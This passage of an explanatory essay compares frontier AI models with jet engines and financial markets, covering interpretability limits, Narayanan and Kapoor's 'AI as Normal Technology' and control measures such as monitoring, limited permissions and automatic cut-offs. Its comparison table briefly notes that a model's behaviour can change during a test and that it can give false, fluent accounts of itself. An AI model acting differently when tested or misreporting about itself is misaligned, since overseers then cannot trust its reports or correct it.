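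More fundamentally, a researcher who can run experiments easily still has to decide which ones to run. Jonas and Kording could record and disable every transistor in their simulated chip, but still didn't discover how it worked. Investigators of the 2010 flash crash at least began with a short list of possible causes they understood, such as a large sale and a late data feed. Someone with a complete recording of a language model begins with billions of numbers, and has to find possible causes in them before she can test any.

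Copying also has a drawback, because every copy of a model has the same weights and so the same faults. A fault in one trader's judgement affects one trader, but if a million customers rely on the same model, they may all get the same wrong answer to the same question.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the best-known case for treating AI like earlier inventions in *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025). They compare it to world-changing technologies such as electricity and the internet, rather than to a separate species that people would have to outwit. They expect the largest effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings around them.

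Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about society and only partly about what is inside a model. A technology can spread through the economy as electricity did and still be stranger inside than a dynamo. They discuss opacity in one example, a commercial tool for predicting sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection). The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, so in some cases it was detecting that a doctor had already spotted the problem. They think an interpretable model or a thorough audit might have exposed the mistake.

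They conclude from cases like this that people should be slow to use complicated models where mistakes are dangerous, and should rely on monitoring, limited permissions and automatic cut-offs instead of waiting for a complete explanation. Exchanges and engine makers use the same kinds of measures. These measures work best when people know what a failure would look like, which is harder to know for an open-ended agent than for a sepsis alarm.

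In a guide to the essay that September, Narayanan and Kapoor explained that by "normal" they didn't mean mundane or predictable. In November 2025 they published a joint article with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The two groups agreed that AI would remain a normal technology until it could do nearly everything people can, and that it would stop being one if companies built and released such a system soon. They also agreed that nobody had found a way to make AI reliably pursue the aims its developers intend. So even the leading defenders of the normal view don't claim it holds for every AI that anyone might build.

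### A new combination of familiar traits

| | Jet engine | Market | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did someone design each part for a purpose? | Yes | Some parts, but not the whole | No |
| Does it have a stated range of use? | Yes | Partly | Only loosely |
| Can its behaviour change during a test? | Only if someone builds that in | Yes | Yes, even if nobody intends it |
| Can it give a false account of itself? | Yes, through faulty gauges | Yes, through late or false data | Yes, in fluent explanations |
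| How long does one version last? | Decades | It changes constantly | Often a year or two in use, but copies can last |
| Can researchers rerun the same event? | Roughly, at great expense | No | Yes, apart from its surroundings |
| Can they record everything inside? | No | Orders and trades, but not reasons | Yes |
| Can they change one part and try again? | Yes, at some expense | Rarely | Yes, cheaply |

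No row of the table sets frontier models apart from both jet engines and markets, if people count as part of a market. Markets share, at least in part, the traits that make models hard to understand, and models are better than engines on most of the traits that help researchers. The best candidate for a difference in kind is that a single company manufactures and sells a model whose parts nobody designed, though selective breeding came close to that long before AI.

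Frontier models therefore differ from jet engines and markets mainly in their combination of traits. This difference still matters because the usual ways of managing engines and markets each depend on something that models lack. Engine certification depends on knowing what the engine is for, so that testers can list the conditions it must survive. Market regulators can't make such a list, but they can usually count on traders having motives that other people recognise.

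How useful each approach is depends on the job. A hospital that uses a model only to turn dictated notes into a standard form can do much of what an engine maker does, by listing the kinds of notes the model will receive and testing it on them. A company that gives the same model a credit card and a week to organise a conference can't make such a list. It would do better to copy the exchange by setting spending limits and pausing the model automatically when something looks wrong.
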